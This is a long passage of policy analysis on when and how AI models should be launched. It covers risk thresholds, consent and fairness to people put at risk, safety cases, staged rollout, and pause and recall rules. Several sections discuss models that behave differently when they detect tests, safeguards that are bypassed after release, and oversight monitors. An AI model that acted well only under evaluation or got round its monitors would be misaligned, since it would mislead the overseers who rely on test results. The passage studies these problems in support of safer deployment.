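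Another common objection is that a tiny probability of a vast harm can outweigh every ordinary consideration, as in Pascal's Wager. One solution is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but this fails when launches are repeated. A million independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. If decision-makers ignore very small risks, they should apply the limit to the combined risk of the whole series, and also ignore equally improbable benefits, such as a minute chance that a chatbot will end all disease.

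The Pascal's Wager objection may not matter much for the most advanced AI, because many people who worry about such AI do not think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Häggström puts the current risk well above 10 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Doubts about Pascal's Wager do not apply to probabilities of that size, so someone who thinks Häggström's estimate is far too high should dispute his evidence.

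Another objection is that the benefits and harms of a launch often fall on different people, which better probabilities would not change. If a model saved 10,000 of its users and led to the deaths of 8,000 people who had never used it, the calculation would show a gain of 2,000 lives, the same as if it had saved 2,000 people and harmed nobody.

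## Consent and fairness towards people put at risk

A launch can do more good than harm and still wrong the people it endangers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden outweigh the total damage to health. The factory would pass a standard risk-benefit analysis, even though its neighbours bear all of that damage and receive only a small share of the money.

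In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. Only one repairman can stop it, and he would have a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. The manager could instead release the gas outdoors, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman would mean 0.9 expected deaths, compared with ten from releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. But if the repairman understands the danger and volunteers, most of that objection disappears, although the probabilities are the same.

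### Does imposing a risk require consent?

In medicine, a doctor must normally explain the risks of a treatment, and the patient may refuse it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, this lets a single non-expert veto some treatments, even against the will of many expert doctors.

If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would need permission from everyone its model might harm. Unlike the hospital patient in Nairobi, who has agreed to nothing, the model's users have arguably given some permission by accepting the terms of service. But many people use chatbots because their jobs leave them little choice, and agreeing to use one model does not mean approving the developer's plans for much more powerful ones.

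Häggström takes a dilemma from Hansson's *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). If each person has a veto, nobody can launch anything that affects large numbers of people. With eight billion people at risk, one objector in a billion would mean eight vetoes. If people have no veto, the procedure may still be a good one, but it is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". A general right of veto would stop much more than AI, since neighbours could forbid each other to drive or to heat their houses with coal.

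The dilemma applies only to risks that individuals cannot opt out of. A hospital can let a patient refuse to have an AI system read her scan, and an employer can let a job applicant ask for a human interviewer, but no developer can let anyone opt out of a cyberattack on the power grid or of extinction. Whoever decides on a launch should therefore let individuals refuse where possible, and justify the remaining risks in some other way.

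### Substitutes for individual consent

Häggström proposes collective consent as a substitute. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he adds that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority cannot consent on behalf of the minority, even if its vote can authorise a decision. If 60 per cent of humanity voted to launch an AI system, 3.2 billion people would still face a risk they had not agreed to. The vote carries most weight when yes voters run the same risk as everyone else, and much less when they can put the danger on others, for example by approving a model that threatens only people with one make of heart implant.

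Another substitute is hypothetical consent, or what people would agree to under fair conditions, for instance if they did not know who they would turn out to be. John Rawls thought such people would choose the arrangement that was best for the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the one with the highest average welfare. Harsanyi's rule might allow the launch of a model that saved 10,000 people and killed 8,000 others, while Rawls's rule would probably forbid it. Hansson concludes that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would reach an agreement. If a theorist assumes that they all have the same attitude, that assumption already determines what they would choose, so their agreement adds nothing.

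Hypothetical consent is most useful when nobody can ask the real person, as when a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious. But a government could ask a representative sample of the people a launch would put at risk.

Compensation can repair some harms, but only if somebody can tell who suffered them. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 people. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody otherwise gets, so doctors can identify all the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent, so statisticians can detect the increase but cannot say which patients would have stayed healthy. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 per cent, an increase nobody can distinguish from chance.

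A launch may cause harms of all these kinds. Investigators might trace a death to a cyberattack on a hospital, but they could not identify which patients died because a chatbot's advice was slightly worse than a nurse's. A compensation fund could pay everyone exposed, but the people who had died could not benefit, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay. Paying people afterwards also does not show that the developer was entitled to endanger them without their consent.

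### An equitable system of risk-taking

Hansson starts from the view that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though stronger considerations can sometimes override it. He rejects the idea that any risk below a certain probability can be ignored. As Robert Nozick observed, people who believe in strict rights think that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so they have no principled way to say how small a chance of death must be before it can be ignored.

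A greater benefit to somebody else cannot be enough to override a person's right not to be put at risk, because that would justify the polluting factory. A greater benefit to the person herself would be enough. But if that were the only exception, she could stop all traffic, since most strangers' journeys endanger her without helping her. Hansson's solution is to look at the whole arrangement, in which she accepts the danger from other people's cars and they accept the danger from hers. People can exchange different risks too. For example, you may live near a factory that makes something I use, while I live near one that makes something you use.

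Even an arrangement that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and lives only slightly better than it would outside society. He therefore proposes that a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...". Under this criterion, a decider must show that a risk is worth taking and also justify exposing this particular person to it.

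Many launches would fail. Suppose a launch brings benefits worth $100 billion and gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If the decider values a life at $10 million, the 8,000 expected deaths count as $80 billion, and the launch passes a risk-benefit test by $20 billion. But suppose the company's owners and customers, 500 million people, receive $92.5 billion of the benefits. Everyone else then receives an average of $1 and bears a risk valued at $10.

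| Group | Benefit per person | Value of the risk per person | Net result per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million owners and customers | $185 | $10 | $175 gain |
| 7.5 billion others | $1 | $10 | $9 loss |

The owners and customers would have to pay $67.5 billion, or $135 each, to compensate the outsiders in advance, and would still be $40 each ahead. This would remove the outsiders' loss, but Hansson also requires that they get a fair share of the advantages, and all the remaining gain would go to one-sixteenth of the people at risk. Dividing that gain equally would leave everyone at risk $2.50 better off.

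No institution could distribute such payments worldwide, though a developer could offer free medical services or pay to protect hospitals in poor countries. It matters that the calculation gives every life the same value. If the decider instead valued lives by what people in each country can afford to pay for safety, endangering the patient in Nairobi would appear to cost almost nothing.

The developer might reply that the person put at risk already benefits from phones and medicines that foreign companies developed for profit, so the relevant system of risk-taking is technological progress as a whole. Hansson does not specify how large a system may be, and almost any launch would pass if the system were large enough. It would be fairer to count only the benefits that depend on accepting risks of this kind. That would exclude vaccines, for example, because people can have them without letting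 companies launch models that help criminals attack hospitals.

### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Under this theory, called contractualism, each person objects only on her own behalf, so a million people with headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

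Contractualists disagree about what a person exposed to a risk may object to. Scanlon originally held the ex post view, which judges principles by their outcomes, so the strongest complaints would come from whoever ended up dead or injured. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view, which judges principles by each person's prospects beforehand.

Two hypothetical launches would each cause 8,000 expected deaths. The first would help criminals attack hospitals everywhere, giving each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, roughly an average American's risk of dying on the roads over three days. The second would reveal a flaw in one make of heart implant. The developer knows that 16,000 people have the implant and each would have a 50 per cent chance of dying.

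Whether the launches are acceptable also depends on their benefits. Suppose in one case that each launch gives everyone a convenience worth $50, and in another that each launch saves 16,000 lives, spread evenly over the world's population, through better medical care.

| Judged by | Benefit | Risk spread over everyone | Risk concentrated on implant wearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospects | Convenience | Acceptable if people value it more than avoiding the small risk | Wrong |
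| Prospects | 16,000 lives saved | Acceptable, since everyone's chance of survival rises | Wrong |
| Outcomes | Convenience | Wrong | Wrong |
| Outcomes | 16,000 lives saved | Acceptable if numbers may decide between equal complaints | Acceptable on the same condition |

If we judge by prospects, the implant wearers have by far the strongest complaint, because they would face an even chance of death in return for $50 or a tiny improvement in their medical care. But each launch would probably kill about 8,000 people, so the two are alike if we judge by outcomes. The philosopher Zameska discusses a principle of this kind, called "Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss", which some people think contractualists who judge by outcomes should accept.

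Both views have awkward results. Judging by outcomes would forbid many ordinary activities, such as driving for pleasure, because over enough journeys somebody will die. Judging by prospects would require the manager in Hansson's example to release the gas and kill about ten neighbours, because each neighbour's risk is far smaller than the repairman's. In a paper on small risks of serious harm, Tomi Francis objects that judging by prospects gives implausibly high priority to identified victims over statistical ones. He also thinks judging by outcomes fails to respect the separateness of persons.

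In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen adds that judging by people's prospects can make irrelevant facts about their identities morally important. Suppose the developer knows that one make of implant has a flaw but not who wears it. Each of the world's eight billion people seems to have only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so the launch looks acceptable. Once the developer reads the list of patients, the launch becomes wrong, so a company that judged by prospects would have a reason not to look. Whoever decides should use the information a reasonable search would have found, even if nobody searched.

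Judging procedures by people's prospects beforehand can also seem to justify terrible ones. A lottery that picked 8,000 people for fatal medical experiments would improve everyone's chances of survival if the experiments saved 16,000 others. But the doctors carrying out the experiments would be killing people whose names they knew. Frick's solution is, roughly, that every step must be justifiable when someone takes it. On this view, if a developer discovers in the second week after launch that attackers are targeting one group of patients, it can't rely on the low risk everyone faced at the start. It must be able to justify to those patients its decision to keep the model available.

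Suikkanen proposes considering both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. That seems the best approach for a launch, because a family that spends years expecting an attack is burdened even if the attack never comes. When the risk falls on a known group, whoever decides on the launch can also do much more about it. Replacing 16,000 implants at $50,000 each would cost $800 million, and the manufacturer could ask each patient for permission. A developer that was able to delay the launch until this was done would have little excuse for refusing.

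A launch with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction gives each person the same risk of death as in the hospital example, and the expected number of deaths is also the same. But the launch in the hospital example will almost certainly kill some people, while this one will probably kill nobody. Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm to a few. Each person's chance of survival also leaves out whether anyone will live after them, which most people care about.

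### Lost work, discrimination and loss of control

A launch can wrong people even if it kills no one. Häggström expects the leading companies' plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if they avoid catastrophe. He considers it an injustice to do this without clear democratic consent. Truthdig's opinion piece *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked the public whether it wants their chatbots. Both companies have consulted people about how their models should behave, which is a different question from whether people want them.

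A translator who loses customers to a cheap AI tool would not normally have a right to stop its launch. People often lose their jobs to competition, and we usually accept this because they gain as consumers and can find other work. In Hansson's terms, they belong to a system that works to their advantage. That justification is much weaker if an AI system can do most of the jobs they might move to. Paying them an income would replace their wages, but not the skills and independence that came with the work.

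Averages can also hide discrimination. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 8 per cent of qualified applicants, both overall and within a minority group. A hiring model that replaces them wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants from the minority and 3 per cent of the rest. If a million qualified people apply, 100,000 of them from the minority, an employer that counts only the total would see wrongful rejections fall from 80,000 to 47,000 and miss that those in the minority rose from 8,000 to 20,000.

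Loss of control is harder to measure. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of anyone who could interfere arbitrarily in your life, whether or not they ever do. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this definition to a superintelligent system with political authority. Even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Less powerful systems can create a milder form of this problem, for instance when a welfare office stops someone's payments on the advice of a model that no official understands. Money would not solve the problem, because the recipient would still need an explanation and someone with the power to change the decision.

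An accountable legislature or regulator has a better claim than the developer to judge whether the benefits of a launch outweigh the harms, but a majority is less trustworthy when the harm falls on a small group. Whoever decides should then seek that group's agreement, and courts should be able to block a launch that violates its members' rights, however large the benefit to everyone else.

### Does superintelligence require humanity's consent?

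Rost reports an argument that nobody may develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent, because doing so would be an impermissible imposition. He attributes this argument to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025.

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to close the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, and to develop powerful, trustworthy tools instead. One of his reasons is that AI systems learn to achieve goals without anyone telling them how, which makes them inherently unpredictable. This also makes informed consent difficult, since a developer cannot fully explain the risks of a system whose behaviour it cannot predict.

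Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. If they are right, consent hardly matters, because almost nobody who understood the danger would agree to a launch. Consent matters more if the risk is nearer to 10 per cent, a figure that many experts accept according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). At that level, informed people could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead.

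Häggström recognises that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a permanent ban. A public statement in late 2025, which Rost says has over 133,000 signatories, set a less demanding condition. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.

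Bostrom rejects the comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, but without superintelligence people will keep dying of disease and old age, and humanity will still face other dangers. Refusing to launch therefore also leaves people facing harms they have not agreed to. The proposal for an international agreement partly concedes this, accepting that a halt would mean giving up beneficial AI and would create some risk of authoritarian rule.

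People would not bear these burdens equally. Bostrom notes that, other things being equal, old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people should. His model of life expectancy shows that their interests can differ sharply. In the earlier example, where a year of safety research cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent, waiting was better on average but not for everyone.

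| Person | Expected years if launched now | Expected years if launched in a year | Better choice for that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill, with one year left on average | 1,120 | 438 | Launch now |
| Healthy, with 60 years left on average | 1,120 | 1,171 | Wait |

A seriously ill person has a strong complaint against waiting, but Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery does not show that she may choose for everyone. A surgeon operates only on the patient who consented, whereas launching superintelligence would endanger healthy people as well. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to develop a treatment that would have saved them. This strengthens the case for waiting but does not fully justify a ban, because a government would also have to use force against people who wanted to develop or use the treatment.

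Neither a launch nor a ban can have everyone's consent, so any choice will be unfair to somebody. Waiting is the better default because a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed by a later vote. But the ban should expire unless the public renews it, so that its supporters must regularly justify it to people who may die before it ends. Governments could also reduce the conflict by supporting narrower medical systems. A tool that helped researchers find a cure for the patient's disease might save her without making anyone else risk their life on superintelligence.

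## Turning the criteria into a test, and launching in stages

After settling how much harm is acceptable and who may bear it, the decider still needs a way to judge a particular model. Someone who wants a launch to go ahead can describe almost any launch as "low risk" or "fair". A useful test has a result, specified in advance, that would stop the launch.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

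Many dangerous industries use risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity has to stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000, while a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this keeping the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The middle band gives a company a reason to keep improving after it has met the minimum, though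 critics find "reasonably practicable" vague.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, because abilities are easier to test than risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier is at the "High" level and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that could open up new routes to severe harm is at the "Critical" level and also needs safeguards during development.

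The harm a model causes depends not only on its abilities but also on how many criminals want to use it and how well their targets are defended. A capability threshold can therefore turn out much stricter or laxer than intended. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a risk threshold instead. The company then traces the steps by which a model could cause the harm and works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities become the capability thresholds that staff apply from day to day. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let them inform a launch decision but not determine it.

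Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to discover a risk and then decide it is acceptable. But the company will be tempted to produce a lower estimate, so somebody else should check the calculation. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limit itself.

A single limit on total harm would also allow a launch that unfairly concentrated that harm on a few people. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits where they endanger schools, hospitals and prisons. A launch test could likewise limit the harm to each identifiable group. The hypothetical launch that endangered people with one make of heart implant would then fail immediately.

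Companies also need to agree on what to measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published. Perplexity might help identify models that need closer examination, but its connection to actual harm is too indirect for it to be the basis of a launch decision.

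### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to shut down a hospital network. A new model would raise each attempt's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The risk it adds is roughly:

added yearly risk = attempts × added chance of success × share of the help that gets past the safeguards

Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.2, or 4 per cent a year, which is about one extra successful attack every 25 years. Safeguards that stop 90 per cent of the help reduce this to 0.4 per cent a year. If the decider has set a ceiling of 0.1 per cent, the launch still fails the test. To pass, the safeguards can let through only 0.1/4, or 2.5 per cent, of the help, so they must stop 97.5 per cent.

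Small changes in the inputs can reverse the verdict.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Help stopped | Added yearly risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safeguards | 20 | 0.2 points | 90% | 0.4% | Fail |
| Better safeguards | 20 | 0.2 points | 98% | 0.08% | Pass |
| Better safeguards, but more attackers | 30 | 0.2 points | 98% | 0.12% | Fail |
| Better safeguards, but weaker in use than in tests | 20 | 0.2 points | 95% | 0.2% | Fail |
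| Better safeguards and a less helpful model | 20 | 0.1 points | 98% | 0.04% | Pass |

The third row is a real possibility, because a model that makes attacks easier may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

The figure of 98 per cent is also uncertain. If testers made 100 attempts to get dangerous help and the safeguards stopped 98 of them, the result would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent, which would put the added risk at 0.25 per cent. Testers would need about 119 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the safeguards stop at least 97.5 per cent of attempts. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that in safety-critical uses, the pessimistic end of the estimate should have to pass as well as the central figure. This rule is sensible by itself, but the rest of the scheme is untested and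 relies on scoring qualities such as "alignment" from 0 to 100, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

No test of the model can show how many criminals will use it. For numbers like this, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends the Delphi technique, a structured way to collect and combine experts' forecasts, which can be anonymous. The answers will still vary. If the experts' estimates range from 10 to 40 attempts, from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of added chance, and from 1 to 5 per cent of help getting through, the added risk could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.8 per cent. Averaging these figures would hide the disagreement. It would be more useful to identify the input that could most easily change the verdict and spend time and money measuring it.

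The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows for some of this uncertainty. It requires developers to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains. The margin should cover the chance that the model becomes more capable after its assessment, that testers failed to bring out its full abilities, or that users get round its safeguards. In the hospital example, a decider might halve the ceiling to 0.05 per cent, so that the safeguards would have to stop 98.75 per cent of the help. The Code also requires developers to report their reasons for going ahead.

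Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own thresholds often leave out such margins. They also point out that in aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. The Code gives outsiders something to check, but it does not set a single limit that every developer must stay within.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The hospital example measures marginal risk, so the result depends on what baseline the decider uses for the world without the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model, or a competitor's.

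If each model is compared only with the one before it, risk can build up even though every launch passes the test. Suppose a company releases ten models, and each adds 0.09 percentage points of yearly risk compared with the previous one. All ten pass a ceiling of 0.1 points, but together they add 0.9 points. Whoever decides on launches can prevent this by comparing every model with the level of risk on one fixed date and keeping a running total of the added risk. The test would then have two parts, a limit on what each launch adds and an absolute limit on the total.

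Under the absolute limit, a careful company's fairly safe model would fail once other developers had used up the whole risk allowance. A regulator could handle this by requiring developers to improve or withdraw the most dangerous existing models. A single company has no such power, which is one reason companies prefer to measure marginal risk.

Deciders must also add up different kinds of risk. A model could pass separate tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, yet carry an unacceptable risk overall. Ziosi and colleagues list this as an open problem because there is no agreed way to combine economic damage, deaths and violations of rights. Some industries accept a new risk if the operator reduces another risk by the same amount. For AI, that could mean offsetting a danger to hospital patients in Nairobi by preventing fraud in California. A decider should allow such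 exchanges only if the people who bear the new risk also get the benefit. Discrimination also needs a separate test, which for a hiring model could be a limit on how many qualified applicants from each group it wrongly rejects.

### Who has to prove what

The invented model's risk is somewhere between 0.01 and 0.8 per cent, and the ceiling is 0.1 per cent, so neither side can prove its case. The decision then depends on which side bears the burden of proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price quotes a fellow philosopher, Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people as possible heart attack victims even though they turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack would be worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people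 go free because convicting an innocent person would be worse.

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, elastic seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied them, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

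In effect, the engineers had to prove that the seals would fail. If NASA had instead required the people who wanted to launch to show that the seals would work in the cold, the shuttle would probably have stayed on the ground.

A strict risk threshold gives no protection if the people deciding treat their target as an estimate of the actual risk. NASA had a strict threshold when it lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. According to Price, its managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 22 per cent, compared with 0.025 per cent at the managers' target. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

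Price suggests commercial aviation as a comparison for AI that might threaten the whole species. He puts the rate of serious accidents at about one in 10 million flights and regards this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. For one launch that could kill eight billion people, that limit would permit 800 expected deaths. It is 30 times as strict as Compton's limit for the Trinity test. But testing could not demonstrate so low a risk, because that would take about 30 million independent trials without a disaster. Requiring such proof would in effect ban any system that could plausibly cause extinction. That may be the right policy, but its supporters should openly defend it as a ban.

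Price's principle is mainly about when to take a danger seriously, and a decider can do so without forbidding the launch. It may be enough to commission better tests, start with fewer users or remove a dangerous ability. More proof should be required when the possible harm is more severe or harder to undo. A translation tool needs little proof, while the hospital model should wait until its developer has narrowed the range. OpenAI took a step in this direction in December 2025. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company had begun planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" risk. A company that starts from this assumption will prepare safeguards even when its tests are inconclusive.

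### Safety cases

Developers can try to meet the burden of proof with a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind requires when a model reaches a dangerous ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and supports each with evidence. For the hospital model, the main claim would be that it adds less than 0.1 per cent a year to the risk of a successful attack. The smaller claims would cover the number of attackers, the help they could get, and the share of that help the safeguards would stop. A critic could then dispute one step without refuting a general assurance that the model is safe.

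*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how demanding this can be. In the sketch, a developer trains a future AI system to be honest through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the better argument. The case depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. If the claims were independent and each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 81 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident in the whole argument, the decider would need about 99.75 per cent confidence in each claim. The sketch lists research problems that would have to be solved before the argument was convincing.

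On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

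The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of what their AI agents did. They would also track how often a model recognised that it was being tested, and stop training if this happened too often. The guidelines covered only training, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before outsiders could use it.

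This is progress, because a written argument lets a later investigator see which assumption failed. But the company that wants to launch also writes the case, and a long document can make weak evidence look stronger. Ziosi and colleagues note that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that they are less useful when the dangers are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. The decider should therefore ask someone independent to write the best case against the launch, and read the two together.

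### Why tests may not predict behaviour in use

Testers can try only a small share of what millions of people will ask a model to do. They may lack the skill or time to bring out its full abilities, and someone may later connect it to tools that make it more capable. Ziosi and colleagues report that red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, regularly misses failures that appear after deployment. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models already in use. Some harms develop over months of conversation, so a test lasting a few minutes cannot reveal them.

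A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it has learned that breaking rules during tests leads to correction, good results may show only that it can detect tests. A decider should therefore give less weight to a clean result when there is evidence that the model detected the test.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model, it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Better tests might have found the failures earlier, but some failures probably became visible only when people gave the model real work.

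### Learning from a limited launch

The experience supports launching in stages. A developer starts with few users and uses, and allows more as monitoring gives it reason for confidence. Each stage provides evidence that the tests could not, while the developer can still reverse its decision. This works only if somebody is prepared to stop between stages. If the developer has already promised customers a date for the general release, the early stages do little more than determine who gets access first.

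Even a well-run small launch provides only weak evidence about rare disasters, though it is good at finding common faults. If 10,000 people use a model for a month without a serious incident, the decider can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 incidents per 10,000 users a month. Among 500 million users, that limit would still allow up to 150,000 incidents a month. To be equally confident that there would be no more than 100 a month, the developer would need about 15 million users to go a month without a serious incident.

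In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. This early stage could therefore make a later launch safer, as well as providing information about the model. But defenders repairing software have little reason to attack a model's safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public in June, researchers reported a way round its safeguards within days. A developer should therefore also pay skilled outsiders to attack the public version before releasing it.

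OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in tiers in September 2026, after deciding that the model might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. It began with a limited set of organisations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users and business customers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group can use the model's full cyber abilities. Dividing access this way is a good idea because most customers lose little when a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, but a stolen account from the top tier could be very dangerous. A gap of a few days between tiers is long enough to find common faults but too short to learn much about slow or rare misuse. Early access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage, so the developer should choose them for what they can teach it or what they can protect.

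Internal use should count as a stage too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know little about how companies decide on it, although the most advanced models usually go to staff first. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with European and Californian law in mind. The framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades human oversight. A written safety case for internal use would help close this gap. Staff should start with tasks in which a mistake cannot reach outsiders.

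### When to widen, pause or recall

Before each stage, a developer should write down what would make it move to the next stage, pause, or withdraw the model. Otherwise, it may have to choose the standard while customers are complaining or a competitor is about to launch. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways to reduce serious risks from AI. Depending on the type of risk, 51 to 78 per cent agreed that limits set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them, would be effective. Only about 8 per cent of the experts came from industry, and the questions assumed that developers would carry out each measure well, so halts might be less effective in practice.

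Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a useful trigger in OpenAI's rules for its own research. When a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, but a serious incident would cost much more.

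A similar rule could apply after a launch. For the invented hospital model, the triggers might look like this:

| Decision | What would trigger it | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Widen access | The pessimistic risk estimate for the larger group is below the ceiling, hired attackers have failed to get round the safeguards for 30 days, and staff have successfully rehearsed a withdrawal | The model stays at its present stage |
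| Pause | Staff cannot dismiss a credible sign of severe misuse within 30 minutes, or the monitoring stops working | The developer pauses the affected ability |
| Recall | The model has contributed to a severe attack, the developer cannot repair a serious flaw within a week, or a new estimate puts the risk above the ceiling | The pause continues until an independent review is complete |

A pause doesn't have to cut off every user. If the danger comes from the model's ability to act on other computers, the developer can disable that ability and let people keep using the model for writing. The developer should also keep an older, safer version ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If a hospital relies on the model, suddenly withdrawing it could harm patients, so the developer should agree on a substitute with the hospital before the launch.

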